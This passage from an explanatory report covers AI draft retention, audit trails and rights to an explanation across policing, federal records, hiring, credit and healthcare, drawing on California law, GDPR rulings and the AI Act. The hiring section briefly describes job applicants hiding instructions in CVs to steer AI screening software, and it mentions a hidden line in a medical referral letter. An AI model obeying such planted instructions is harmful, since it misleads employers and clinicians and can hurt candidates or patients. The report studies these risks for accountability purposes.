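- keep an audit trail for the same period, showing who used the AI and which footage it drew on

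The law only requires an agency to keep the first draft. The agency can delete a second draft, even if that is the one the officer edited. The audit trail doesn't have to include the model version, the prompt or the officer's edits, though comparing the first draft with the signed report will reveal many of the edits. The law's definition of AI covers software that works from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but arguably not a general chatbot that an officer types notes into.

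Knowing which footage the software used can be as important as having the draft. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any reader would catch that error, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the report might have included a plausible line about a gun, and someone would have had to play the recording to find its source.

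US federal agencies have much looser rules on drafts. Using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which agencies received in August 2026. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision or circulating it. Even then, agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once the next version exists.

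That saves agencies from storing millions of trivial prompts, but someone has to decide what is important before any dispute arises. In the referral case, the letter's extracted text looked unimportant until the pharmacist queried the dose a week later. California avoids the problem by requiring police to keep every first draft.

### Hiring: hidden text and human decisions

Hiring, unlike medicine, has a rough estimate of how often people hide text in real documents. In October 2025 the staffing company ManpowerGroup told The New York Times that it detects hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scans with AI. The figure comes from one company, and it overstates how common prompt injection is, because some applicants hide instructions to the software, as in David C's example, while others only hide extra keywords. But it shows that many ordinary people will try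 a trick like this when they have something to gain and expect no serious penalty.

People who send referral letters have less to gain than job applicants, so the rate in medicine is probably much lower. But patients who want a particular drug, or clinics that want a referral accepted, have motives closer to a job applicant's.

If a hidden instruction works, the employer may hire the wrong person, and a better candidate may lose the job without learning why. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a job, a loan or a benefit. There are exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can usually demand human review and contest the result.

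Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, employers can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve the software's results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The batch refusals at Cigna would fail that standard.

The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company can therefore come under Article 22 even when another organisation formally makes the decision.

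A patient might try the same argument about draft orders that doctors nearly always sign. That case would be harder to win, because a doctor who has examined the patient adds more to the decision than a loan officer who reads a score. The patient's case would be stronger if the hospital's log showed that doctors almost never opened the chart before signing.

The EU's AI Act also classes software as high-risk if it scores people's creditworthiness or filters job applications. The Act's duties on logs and oversight apply to such software from December 2027. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

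In US hiring, some of the pressure comes from discrimination law. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. In 2024 a federal court let Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, pursue a discrimination claim against the hiring software maker Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, software makers could share the liability that now falls mostly on employers.

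### The right to an explanation

A person who wants to contest a decision has to know how the organisation reached it. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

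The court suggested that a company could explain a result by telling the person how different data would have changed it. An employer could find this out by rerunning a job application with one detail removed, as in the hospital's test of the hidden line, as long as it has kept the input and can still use the same model.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision involving a high-risk AI system seriously affects them, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the Act's list of stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, which doesn't include AI inside medical devices. A rejected job applicant could therefore demand an explanation, but the woman in the referral case probably couldn't. The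 GDPR would let her ask for a copy of her personal data, but its rules on automated decisions might not help her because a doctor signed the order.

US rights to an explanation or an appeal vary by field. Whether or not they use AI, lenders must give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. For federal services, the White House memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) directed agencies to give people harmed by "high-impact" AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An appeal is more useful to most people than an explanation alone, but appeals are hard to argue without knowing what went wrong.

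### What a hospital could borrow

California's practice is the easiest to copy. A hospital could keep the assistant's first draft with the signed version for as long as it keeps the chart. A 300-word draft is about two kilobytes, so 20,000 drafts a month would need only about 40 megabytes of storage. In the referral case, the draft would show who chose the dose, but the hospital would still need the full input to find out why.

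Clinicians may worry that a saved draft will be used against them, especially if they overruled it and the patient did badly. SB 524 partly addresses a similar problem for police. It provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, so a mistake in the draft isn't attributed to the officer. Health law could treat drafts of medical notes the same way. This would protect a doctor who corrected the assistant's error, but a lawyer could still point out that the doctor had rejected its advice.

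Hospitals could adopt finance's requirement that the original of an edited record be recoverable, as well as its separate logins for agents. They would find it harder to copy the practice of keeping agents out of systems that carry out actions. A broker loses some convenience if an agent can't trade, but a clinic with too few staff may want an agent precisely because it can renew prescriptions.

Checking sources before signing, as lawyers do, would also help in healthcare, but it transfers least well. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by searching legal databases, without knowing anything about the client. There is no such test for a dose, because it can be right for one patient and wrong for another. The doctor has to check it against facts about the patient, some of which may come from the same letter as the error. Police, by contrast, can check a report against a recording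 made independently of it.

Records and a right to an explanation help mainly after the harm. A court can strike out a false brief, and a regulator can order a broker to repay a client, but compensating a patient who bleeds after a week on the wrong dose does not undo the bleed. A hospital that adopted all these rules would still need a way to stop a wrong order before the pharmacy fills it.
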